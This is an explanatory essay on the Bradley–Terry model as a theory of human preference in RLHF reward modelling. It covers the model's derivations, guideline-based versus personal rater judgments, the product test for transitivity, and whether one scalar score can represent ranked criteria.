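# Bradley–Terry and random-utility models as a theory of human preference

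## The Bradley–Terry model and how it turns comparisons into a score

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model of paired comparisons, or judgments about which of two items is better. It gives each item a number and makes the chance that one item beats another depend on the gap between their numbers. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. Researchers have since used it to rank chess players, college sports teams, wines, universities and academic journals, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). AI developers also use it to score chatbot responses. They ask people which of two responses is better and fit the model to the answers, which gives them a score for any response. Then they train the chatbot to write responses that score highly.

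The Bradley–Terry model is a random utility model. In such models, each option has a value that is partly random, and the chooser takes the option with the highest value at the time. Psychologists and economists developed these models to describe how people choose, so a developer who uses the Bradley–Terry formula adopts a theory of human preference, intentionally or not. Preference here means a person's own ranking of one option over another, all things considered.

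### From a rater's click to a score

A rater sees a prompt and two responses and clicks on the better one. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on training language models gives an example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Response A explains that molecules in the atmosphere scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B says vaguely that light interacts with the atmosphere and that it is all just physics. The rater picks A. Raters often apply a written guideline about what counts as better rather than their personal taste, but the click looks the same in the data either way.

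Each stored record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Some interfaces also ask how much better the winner is, and Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale for this. But Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. For Llama 2, Meta tried to use the extra information by requiring a larger gap between the two responses' scores when raters had a strong preference, but its Llama 3 team dropped this after seeing diminishing gains.

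The Bradley–Terry model supposes that each response has an unobserved number, its latent score, written r. The chance that A beats B is then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. An older way of writing the same formula gives each item a positive strength p = e^r, so that A wins with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). The odds of A winning, meaning its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, are p(A) / p(B), and the natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, is the score gap. Only score gaps affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged.

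Suppose now that raters compare A with B a hundred times and A wins 73. To find the gap d between the two scores, a statistician writes down the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed clicks as a function of d. If the clicks are independent of one another, their probabilities multiply:

likelihood = σ(d)^73 × (1 − σ(d))^27.

The best estimate is the d that makes this largest. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 73 × (1 − σ(d)) = 27 × σ(d), so σ(d) = 0.73 and d = ln(73/27), which is about 1.0.

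With only two responses, the model just rewrites a percentage, but adding a third lets it predict the result of a comparison nobody has made. If B also beats C in 73 of 100 comparisons, the gap from B to C is again about 1.0, so the gap from A to C must be about 2.0, and the model predicts that A will beat C about 88% of the time. In terms of odds, 73 to 27 is about 2.7 to 1, and multiplying 2.7 by itself gives 7.3 to 1. The prediction depends entirely on the assumption that all three responses sit on one line and that distances along it add up, and raters could easily prove it wrong.

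### Training a network to give the score

When the set of competitors is fixed and each plays often, little is needed beyond the calculation above. Chatbot responses in training data meet neither condition. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts the two cases. On a public arena site where people compare the answers of competing chatbots, 130 chatbots met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In a typical training dataset, each response appears in a single comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The developer also needs scores for responses that nobody has written yet.

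The solution is to predict scores from features of the items, much as an analyst might rate a new sports team by its budget and players. Statisticians were doing this with the Bradley–Terry model by 1973. The present-day version is a reward model, a neural network trained on comparisons to score any pair of prompt and response. It is usually a language model with one added layer that outputs a single number at the end of the response.

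Training uses the same likelihood as before, turned into a quantity to minimise. For each record the loss is

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the network gives both responses the same score, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the chosen response leads by 1, and rises to 1.31 if the rejected response leads by 1. Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability the network had given to the wrong outcome: 0.5 when the scores are level, 0.27 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 0.05 when it leads by 3. Minimizing the average loss over the dataset is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, points out.

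A single click records which response a rater chose, not a probability such as 73%. Taken alone, it would push the two scores apart without limit, because the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows. The gap stays moderate because the network must score similar responses similarly, and raters sometimes choose the other way on similar pairs. Limited training also helps; Lambert notes that developers usually pass over the data only once, to avoid overfitting. The fitted gap therefore depends on which pairs the network treats as similar, as well as on the raters' judgments. Sun and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons, a simple network trained on this loss approaches the true choice probabilities. Their proof assumes that those probabilities come from a utility function through the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the function is smooth enough to learn.

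### What training does with the score

The fitted score becomes a "reward" when developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. The standard procedure maximises

average score − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities over responses have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. Without that price the trained model drifts towards odd responses on which the reward model is simply mistaken.

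*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) shows that in the best solution, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Suppose the starting model wrote two responses equally often and their scores differ by 1, which means about 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring one. If β is 0.5, the ideal trained model writes that response about 7 times as often as the other. If β is 0.1, it does so about 22,000 times as often, so a majority preference among raters can become near-certainty in the model's output.

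The sizes of the gaps between scores matter in the procedure with a distance penalty, because stretching the scores changes how strongly the trained model favours the better response. Sun and colleagues, however, argue that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order, since any rescaling that keeps the order will pick out the same best response. Their argument does hold when a developer generates a batch of responses and keeps the top scorer for each prompt, a common and simple use of reward models.

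Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It substitutes the solution above into the Bradley–Terry formula, so it makes the same assumptions about raters.

### Two derivations

The logistic formula looks like a convenience, and partly it is one. It also follows from two quite different ideas about choice.

One is due to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 proposed a rule for choosing from a set of any size. Suppose people choose A from a menu of three options 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Luce's rule is that removing C leaves the proportion between A and B alone. The odds stay at 5 to 3, and A now wins 62.5% of the time. In general, if v(A) is the probability of choosing A from the full menu, then the probability of choosing A from any smaller set S is

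v(A) / (sum of v over all options in S).

When the set contains only A and B, the probability of choosing A is v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)). If r is the logarithm of v, this equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), the Bradley–Terry formula. The choice probabilities determine v only up to a constant factor, and r only up to an added constant.

Luce argued for the rule by considering choices made in stages, where a person first narrows the options and then picks from what remains. He held that for simple decisions, the final result should not depend on how the person narrowed the options. Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce expected complex choices to depend on the intermediate groupings, and comparing two long answers to a medical question is a complex choice.

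The other derivation assumes that each response has a momentary value U, equal to its score plus a random disturbance, U(A) = r(A) + ε(A), and that the rater chooses the response with the higher U. It also assumes that the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many random quantities. The chance that a Gumbel variable falls below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

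Write d for r(A) − r(B). Response A wins when ε(B) is less than ε(A) + d. If ε(A) happens to equal t, that has probability exp(−e^(−(t+d))). Weighting this by the density of ε(A) at t, which is e^(−t) × exp(−e^(−t)), and adding up over all t gives

P(A beats B) = ∫ e^(−t) × exp(−e^(−t) × (1 + e^(−d))) dt.

The substitution s = e^(−t) reduces the integral to that of exp(−s × (1 + e^(−d))) from zero to infinity, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), or σ(d), the Bradley–Terry formula. Normally distributed disturbances would give a slightly different S-curve, but Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually give very similar fits. The logistic version prevailed partly because it is mathematically convenient. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a related approach to recover the formula as a special case of a more general probabilistic reward model.

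Between them the derivations bring out four assumptions:

- Scalar value: each response to a prompt has one number, and nothing else about the response affects how it fares in a comparison.
- Transitivity: if A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what else is on offer.
- Logistic noise: the chance of winning rises with the score gap along the logistic curve, and along the same curve for every pair.

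The assumptions overlap, since a single score and the logistic curve together imply transitivity. It is still useful to separate them because different observations count against each. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, that is evidence against transitivity whatever the shape of the noise. Raheja and Pochhi say that in practice people violate both transitivity and the model's assumption that choice probabilities depend only on score differences.

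### From judging weights to training chatbots

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone began this line of work in 1927 with the law of comparative judgment. He assumed that a stimulus, such as a weight or a specimen of handwriting, produces a sensation that varies from one occasion to the next, and that this variation is normally distributed. He could then infer how far apart two stimuli lie on a psychological scale from how often people judged one to exceed the other. He soon applied the method to attitudes, asking people which of two statements about capital punishment was more favourable. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley–Terry formula as a way to rate chess players from tournament results.

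Little happened for about a quarter of a century, until Bradley and Terry, who did not know of Zermelo's paper, rediscovered the formula in 1952. Luce derived it from the choice rule in 1959, and the economist Jacob Marschak took up random utility around 1960. In 1967 Thompson and Singh showed that extreme-value noise, which includes Gumbel noise, leads to Bradley–Terry. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden made the logit model a standard tool for studying choices among separate options. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that the reward model's formula is a binary logit model, so training a reward model amounts to estimating the kind of choice model economists have long used.

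Machine learning researchers adopted the formula in the 21st century. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed that they could use human comparisons to train an agent without writing a reward function. In 2022, OpenAI set the pattern for chatbots with InstructGPT. It trained a language model on good example answers, fitted a reward model to comparisons of the language model's responses, and then trained the language model to score highly on the reward model.

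That sequence no longer covers all of training. When a program can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or code that must pass a test, developers in 2026 reward the correct result directly, without a rater. They can also use a rubric grader, a language model that marks a response against a written list of criteria and combines the marks into a score. A rubric grader needs no comparisons, but someone has to decide how much each criterion counts, which a Bradley–Terry fit infers from the clicks. Developers still use comparisons for questions with no right answer to check, such as which explanation is clearer or which of two poems is better. Lambert describes the binary choice, fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, as still the normal way to train on comparisons.

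The comparisons also no longer come only from people. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method replaced human judgments of harmlessness with those of a language model using a short list of written principles. Some developers build pairs automatically by matching a correct solution with an incorrect one, or a response that follows an instruction with one that doesn't. The same loss function can be used for all these pairs, including those that don't record any human preference.

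### A device or a theory

People who use the formula can mean two different things by it.

One can treat the Bradley–Terry model as a way to summarise comparisons. The scores then record which responses tend to beat which others, and they are useful if they rank new responses well. Lambert takes this view, calling the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process.

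Or they may treat it as a theory of how people prefer. On this view, the responses have real values for the rater, or for the population of raters, before anyone compares them, and each click measures those values with some error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this language when it describes observed preferences as a noisy reflection of underlying strengths. In a version that Sun and colleagues spell out in full, every response has a fixed true utility, and each annotator judges without randomness but with a personal bias. The biases are distributed across annotators so that they produce the logistic curve, which means the "noise" is disagreement between people. Sun and colleagues add that placing the randomness in the act of comparing works equally well and gives the same formula.

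A good fit cannot establish the theory, because different assumptions lead to the same Bradley–Terry formula. Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen derivations, and several have nothing to do with psychology. In one, the probabilities are those that match each item's total number of wins and otherwise assume as little as possible. Others start from sudden-death play-offs or from conkers, a British playground game.

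A fit that runs smoothly also doesn't show that the theory holds, because the procedure returns scores even when the assumptions are false. In the earlier example, A beat B and B beat C in 73 of 100 comparisons each, so the model predicted that A would beat C in 88 of 100. If raters instead choose A over C in only 60, no three scores can produce those percentages. The fit uses only each response's total wins, here 133, 100 and 67, and gives gaps of about 0.46 between neighboring scores. These scores imply that A beats B 61% of the time and C 72% of the time. Both figures are about twelve points off, too far to be due to chance with a hundred comparisons per pair. The fit still produces a sensible ranking of A, B, C, but it is wrong about how these raters judge, and the error can't be detected from the scores alone.

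A developer who only wants a ranking can tolerate a good deal of misfit. One who takes a gap of 1.0 as the amount by which people prefer A, or who says that a chatbot trained on the score gives people what they prefer, is relying on the theory. Stanford's *Conclusion* to a textbook on learning from human preferences similarly describes the noise and independence assumptions as claims about human cognition that may or may not hold. Thurstone tested such claims on people judging weights and handwriting, and economists test them on people choosing for themselves. Both situations differ from that of a rater who applies somebody else's written guideline to two chatbot responses.

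## What a rater judges when following a guideline

Suppose a rater compares two accurate answers to a question about removing limescale from a kettle. One is long and friendly, and the rater enjoys reading it. The other is brief. The employer has told raters to choose the shorter answer when both are accurate, so the rater picks the brief one. The record lists that answer as "chosen", and anyone who treats the record as a preference will wrongly conclude that this person likes brief answers.

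A guideline-based judgment is a comparison that a rater makes by applying written instructions about what counts as better, whatever the rater personally likes. A rater who dislikes A can sincerely say "A is better by these instructions" because that statement, unlike "I prefer A", is about the two responses and the instructions rather than the speaker.

Other people can correct a guideline-based judgment. A supervisor can point out that A contains a mistake the rater missed, but can't sensibly tell the rater "you don't really prefer A". Developers also test raters by comparing their judgments with reference answers, which makes sense if rating is a skill but not if it is a matter of taste. When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, it compared their rankings with its researchers' own and set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with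 human feedback* (2022). *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports admitting raters only after they had matched at least 80% of the answers fixed in advance.

If two raters apply the same guideline and reach opposite answers, either one of them has made a mistake or the guideline leaves the case open. By contrast, two people who prefer different responses may both be reporting their preferences accurately.

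Some researchers do ask for the rater's own taste. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) told 3,603 raters in five countries to rely solely on their own opinions and preferences. It contrasted this with the external rubric under which, it said, "preference" data (its quotation marks) is often collected. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants picked the answer they would prefer to receive. Such choices come close to preferences in the ordinary sense, but they are not especially stable. When participants judged 75 of the comparisons again in another session, they favoured the same response in only 68% of them.

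### Goodness of a kind

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the comparisons used in RLHF are typically not the raters' preferences as end users. They call these comparisons "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, meaning judgments of how good something is as a thing of its kind, such as a summary or an assistant's reply. Similarly, a dog-show judge compares each dog with a written standard for its breed, and may personally prefer a dog that fits its standard less well.

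These judgments are also specific to a context. Raters have judged how well a robot achieves its goal, or how well a response follows a prompt's instructions. Neither question is about what would be good for the rater, or good overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that if the answers are preferences at all, they derive from standards such as harmlessness and truthfulness, and that a machine can learn an approximation of those standards from them.

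Part of the dispute is about what "preference" means. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it can mean a disposition to choose an option, a liking for it, or an all-things-considered judgment in its favour. The rater who clicked on the brief kettle answer showed a disposition to choose it, at least at work and under that instruction, and an economist could fairly call this a revealed preference. But the click doesn't show which answer the rater likes or which the rater thinks is best overall, and those two can also differ. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. Their answers might be a fair guide to what they would enjoy, but not to whether such a chatbot should exist once legal and moral considerations are taken into account.

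Published instructions support the goodness-of-a-kind reading. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT used written instructions that defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples and usually gave priority to the last two: "For most tasks, being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful." With a narrow exception, a rater who would personally trade some accuracy for a more useful answer had to set that preference aside.

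OpenAI used that ranking for its final evaluations. Earlier, when it collected the comparisons that trained the reward model, it had instructed raters to put helpfulness first. The raters' own tastes are unlikely to have reversed between the two stages along with the instructions. Changing the instructions would have had little point if the raters' choices simply recorded what they liked.

Such data still reflect a preference, but it is the designers' rather than the raters'. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls this use of raters "extension" because they extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. Coyne quotes OpenAI's researchers acknowledging this about InstructGPT: "we are aligning to our preferences".

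### When the instructions are loose

The wording of a question doesn't settle how people answer it, and some instructions are very short. For the dataset described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest response. It told them that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise largely let them use "their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful, so each rater had to supply the standard for judging how good a response was.

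*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on how guidelines affect raters' judgments. Three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group was asked whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second was asked whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, and was given detailed guidelines. The third was asked the same question as the second, but was given only a short definition.

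| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Question about personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Question about criteria, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Question about criteria, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the agreement chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. People with the short definition agreed no more than people reporting their feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with little instruction tend to apply their own views. So asking about criteria instead of feelings made little difference by itself, and it was the detailed guidelines that raised agreement. However, the participants labelled single posts on a contested subject, and raters comparing two answers about kettles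 might disagree less.

This is the best evidence against applying the goodness-of-a-kind claim to every RLHF dataset. When a developer asks raters to judge helpfulness, many may instead report something close to which response they like.

Even a detailed guideline leaves gaps. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) sorts pairs of responses by which response, if either, each principle in a list favours. In a consensus, at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. In a conflict, some principles favour one response and some favour the other. For example, "take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "see a doctor" does better at referring people to experts. In a case of indifference, no principle favours either response. The study used the language model GPT-4o to judge pairs on each of 21 principles separately, and found conflict in about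 15–20% of pairs in two safety datasets. Where the principles reached a consensus, human raters went against it in 28.9% of pairs in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU's Safe-RLHF.

These figures show how far raters' choices can stray from a plausible set of rules, but they don't show raters disobeying instructions. Neither dataset came with a complete list of principles, so Buyl and colleagues borrowed the 21 they used from a separate project. Errors by GPT-4o may also explain some of the mismatch.

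Raters don't have to fill gaps in the rules with their own taste. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that applying a general principle always takes interpretation, because someone must decide which features of the case matter and which principle prevails. A judge still tries to give a legal answer when the statute doesn't settle a case. A rater in the same position might ask what the guideline's writer would have wanted or what would help the person who wrote the prompt, or might just pick the response that is nicer to read.

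Some developers leave these gaps on purpose. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* gave its 16 raters definitions of four dimensions of quality but no fixed weights, to capture how people trade the dimensions off. The raters applied a shared standard on each dimension but decided for themselves how much each one mattered. For borderline cases, OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT told raters to ask "which output would you rather receive" from a customer assistant trying to help. That is nearly a question about the rater's own preference, which the rest of the page is meant to override.

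A dataset can therefore mix the two kinds of judgment, sometimes within a single rater's work. Coyne expects vague instructions to produce a "fragmented hodgepodge", in which some raters try to guess what the company wants, others apply an independent standard and others decide for themselves. The two kinds are hard to separate afterwards because, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out, raters usually keep no record of which guideline they relied on for each item.

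Some clicks may express no view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion and construct preferences on the spot from cues in the situation. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This finding counts against reading every click as a preference, but it does not support reading every click as a careful application of rules.

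The goodness-of-a-kind claim is convincing when the guideline is detailed and determines which item in the pair is better, but weaker when the guideline is only a sentence or two long or its criteria conflict.

### The parts of a guideline

Published guidelines differ in length and emphasis, but their writers draw on a small stock of devices.

A veto is a flaw that makes a response lose the comparison regardless of its other merits. Buyl and colleagues call a principle "absolute" if a rater sides with it in every conflict, and give the European Union's ban on torture as a legal example. Strict vetoes are rarer in practice than one might expect. OpenAI's raters came close to applying one in "high stakes" domains such as medical or legal advice, where extra helpfulness could not make up for even a slight loss of truthfulness or harmlessness.

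Ranked criteria are more common. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. Its raters considered five things in descending order of priority: unsupported claims, whether the answer dealt with the core question, further helpful information, coherence and citation errors, and irrelevant material. Criteria have lexical priority if a lower one counts only when the higher ones do not decide, just as the second letter affects dictionary order only when the first letters match. The WebGPT ranking was looser, since OpenAI asked raters to follow it roughly and use their best judgment.

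A threshold stops small differences from deciding the result. OpenAI's InstructGPT guideline uses phrases such as "much more helpful" and "only slightly less truthful", so raters have to decide where "much" begins. The guideline published with NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (2025) uses numbers instead. Raters first score each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and a gap of two points or more corresponds to "much better".

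A guideline writer who sets a threshold must also choose what to measure. NVIDIA's raters weigh the overall impact of errors, not their number. In one example from the guideline, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The first response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the second names England but gets the date and city right. The first is better, even though it has two errors and the second has one.

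Raters may reverse the usual order of criteria in circumstances the guideline specifies. InstructGPT's raters could prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless response if it was much more helpful and the task was not in a high-stakes domain. In WebGPT, irrelevant material was the lowest-priority criterion but could rank higher in extreme cases.

Finally, the guideline's writer must decide what raters do when neither response is better. OpenAI let raters mark a tie in both projects, and dropped the ties before training InstructGPT's reward model. Under NVIDIA's guideline, raters slightly prefer the shorter response when they consider the two tied. They may also rate a response "slightly better" when the difference is a matter of personal preference, so some taste enters the ratings.

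### The kettle guideline

A small invented guideline puts several of these parts together. The prompt is "How do I descale my kettle?", and the rater applies three rules in order:

1. A response that contains a dangerous step loses to one that does not.
2. If rule 1 does not decide, a response with at least two fewer factual errors than the other wins.
3. If rule 2 does not decide either, the shorter response wins.

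The kettle rater applies the rules in strict order, using a later rule only when the earlier ones don't decide. Rule 1 is a veto, rule 2 has a threshold, and rule 3 breaks any remaining ties, much as NVIDIA's preference for the shorter response does. Unlike NVIDIA's raters, the kettle rater counts errors without weighing them. The rules have no exceptions, and the rater cannot call a tie.

The rater has four responses to compare, two at a time:

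| Response | Factual errors | Length | Dangerous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 300 words | No |
| B | 1 | 200 words | No |
| C | 2 | 100 words | No |
| D | 0 | 50 words | Yes |

Response A explains descaling with citric acid thoroughly and correctly. B gives sound directions but calls limescale a kind of rust. C makes the same mistake and also calls citric acid an alkali, but its directions would still clean the kettle. D is short and contains no false statement, but one of its steps is to add bleach to the vinegar, which gives off poisonous chlorine gas. The rater counts that step under rule 1, not as a factual error.

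The rules decide every comparison among these four responses, so the rater never has to rely on a personal preference for thorough or short answers.

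## The assumption that one number ranks every response

A model that gives each response a single latent score cannot represent a pair of responses that nobody can rank, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The score also combines merits such as accuracy, warmth and brevity into one number, which seems to require that a large enough gain in any one of them can make up for a loss in another.

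Both requirements are weaker than they sound, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. They don't have to rank a sonnet against first-aid advice, and a reward model can give accuracy much more weight for a medical question than for a joke.

### The product test

Write p(AB) for the chance that A beats B, and v(A) for A's strength, so that the odds p(AB)/p(BA) equal v(A)/v(B). Multiplying the odds around a triangle of three responses gives

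p(AB)/p(BA) × p(BC)/p(CB) × p(CA)/p(AC) = v(A)/v(B) × v(B)/v(C) × v(C)/v(A) = 1,

because each strength appears once above the line and once below. Rearranged, this becomes

p(AB) × p(BC) × p(CA) = p(BA) × p(CB) × p(AC).

Economists call this Luce's product rule. The left side is the probability that three independent comparisons form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and the right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, explain that raters may contradict themselves under the rule, but not systematically, because the two cycles are equally likely.

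Under Bradley–Terry, three independent comparisons are as likely to produce the circle A over B, B over C, C over A as the reverse circle. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. The two circles have probabilities 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90, which are both about 0.056, so these percentages fit the model. If A beats C only 60% of the time, the probabilities are 0.225 and 0.0375. The first circle is now six times as likely as the second, so these percentages don't fit the model, even though most raters still favour A over B, B over C and A over C.

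Alós-Ferrer and Mihm extend the product test to circles of any length and prove that choice data fit Luce's model exactly when every circle in the data passes. The usual reward-model dataset compares each response only once, so it contains no circles and cannot fail the test. They also prove that the data determine the relative scores of two items only if a chain of comparisons links them. In the usual dataset, only the reward model's neural network links one pair to another. To run the test, a developer would have to pay raters to compare the same three responses in all three pairings, many times.

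### Wider families of models

Preferences can fail the product test even when a single score ranks every response, because the test also assumes the logistic curve. Comparing Bradley–Terry with less restrictive related models helps to separate the two assumptions.

The most general random utility model allows any probability distribution over rankings. For each comparison, a ranking is drawn at random from the distribution, and the rater picks whichever response is higher in it. This model can produce the failing percentages above. Suppose 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, 15% rank them B, C, A, 15% rank them C, A, B, and 10% rank them C, B, A. Each rater is consistent, yet together they choose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time.

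Even this model excludes some results, for a reason Border (2007) gives in *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality*. Anyone who ranks C above A must also rank either C above B or B above A, wherever they place B. So the rate at which C beats A cannot exceed the rate at which C beats B plus the rate at which B beats A. In the example, that limit is 25% plus 25%, or 50%.

A narrower family of models keeps Bradley–Terry's single score for each response and its independent random errors, but the errors can follow any distribution, as long as it is the same for every response. The probability that one response beats another then depends only on the difference between their scores, and increases with it. This relationship follows a normal cumulative curve in Thurstone's model with equal spreads and a logistic curve in Bradley–Terry.

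| Model | How often A beats C, if A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time each |
|---|---|
| Any distribution over rankings | 50% to 100% |
| One score, any curve | 75% to 100% |
| One score, normal curve | 91% |
| Bradley–Terry | 90% |

If raters choose A over C 85% of the time, a model with a single score per response could still fit, using a differently shaped curve. If they choose A only 60% of the time, no curve will make a model fit if its odds depend only on the score gap.

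The wide model is flexible because it places few restrictions on choices. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) imagine a politician who tosses a coin to decide whether to act as a staunch Republican or a committed socialist, and whose choices fit a random utility model perfectly. A distribution over rankings makes good sense as a description of a crowd, but when applied to one rater it may describe someone who has no settled preference.

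### Vetoes and ranked criteria in one number

A guideline with a veto looks like an obvious counterexample to the assumption that one number ranks every response, because no other merit can offset a vetoed flaw. In the kettle guideline, for example, response D's brevity cannot make up for its dangerous step.

One number can express this. The kettle guideline's threshold of two errors causes a separate problem, with transitivity, so suppose for now that any difference in the number of errors decides. Then let

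score = −(words) − 1,000 × (errors) − 100,000 if a step is dangerous.

A scores −300, B scores −1,200, C scores −2,100 and D scores −100,050. As long as responses have fewer than 1,000 words and fewer than 100 errors, the response that the simplified rules favour always has the higher score. D's merits raise its score, but they can never add up to 100,000 points. The formula treats one error as equal to 1,000 words, but no two responses within the limit differ in length by that much. A single score therefore does not require that enough of one merit can always outweigh another.

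The formula fails for a response of 1,500 words with no errors, which scores below B's 200 words and one error. Replacing the word count with the fraction words/(words + 1) fixes this. The fraction is always below 1, so if the score subtracts it and a full point for each error, a response with fewer errors always scores higher, regardless of length.

In *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020) prove the general result that one number can represent criteria ranked in strict order of priority if and only if every criterion except the lowest has countably many levels. Countable means that the levels can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. They construct this number by leaving a gap around each level of the higher criterion and compressing the lower criterion into that gap.

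The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that there are no such gaps when the higher criterion varies continuously. *Utility Maximization 2* (Dean) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose accuracy can take any real value and always comes before warmth, which is either 1 or 2. At each level of accuracy, the warm response must score higher than the cold one, so the two scores are the ends of an interval on the number line. A more accurate response must outscore both, so intervals for different levels of accuracy never overlap. Each interval therefore contains a fraction that lies in no other. But accuracy has as many levels as there are real numbers, and there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such scores can exist. Blending the criteria does not always avoid the problem. *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) extends the argument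 to some cases in which the top criterion is itself a mixture, such as a car buyer's overall balance of safety and mileage.

Debreu's result can't rule out scalar rewards for chatbots, though it is sometimes taken as a reason to doubt them. A response is a finite string of characters, so one could in principle list every possible response, and any consistent ranking of a list can be turned into scores. In practice, a single score can leave little room for lower-priority qualities. If a reward model grades accuracy in a thousand steps and always puts accuracy before warmth, every difference in warmth has to fit within one accuracy step.

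Bradley–Terry also needs more than a correct ranking, because choices can fail the product test even when one number ranks every response correctly. A rater who follows the simplified kettle rules but makes a mistake in 5% of comparisons, regardless of the pair, will choose A over B, B over C and A over C 95% of the time each. The model multiplies the 19-to-1 odds of A over B by the 19-to-1 odds of B over C to get 361 to 1, so it predicts that A will beat C 99.7% of the time instead of 95%.

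This matters beyond a toy guideline because people do seem to rank criteria this way. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which about two-thirds of participants used such rules to evaluate smartphones.

### Responses that nobody can rank

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, James Griffin called such a priority "trumping" when any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another, and "discontinuity" when enough of one value outranks any amount of another. Griffin counted both as kinds of incommensurability, yet both can produce a complete ranking, as the veto on D does. The encyclopedia distinguishes a narrow use of "incommensurable", for things that people can rank but not measure in common units, from a broader use for things that they cannot even rank. The narrow kind casts doubt on what the gaps between scores mean, while the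 broader kind casts doubt on whether a single score can represent preferences at all.

Two responses can be unequal even when a rater can't say that either is better. For example, a writer whose novel ten publishers have rejected might ask what to do next. Response X frankly explains what usually goes wrong with first novels, while response Y warmly encourages the writer to keep going. A rater reads both carefully and can't say that either is better. If X and Y were equally good, any improvement to X would make it better than Y. Deleting a clumsy sentence from X produces X+, which the rater readily agrees is better than X, but the rater still can't say that X+ is better than Y.

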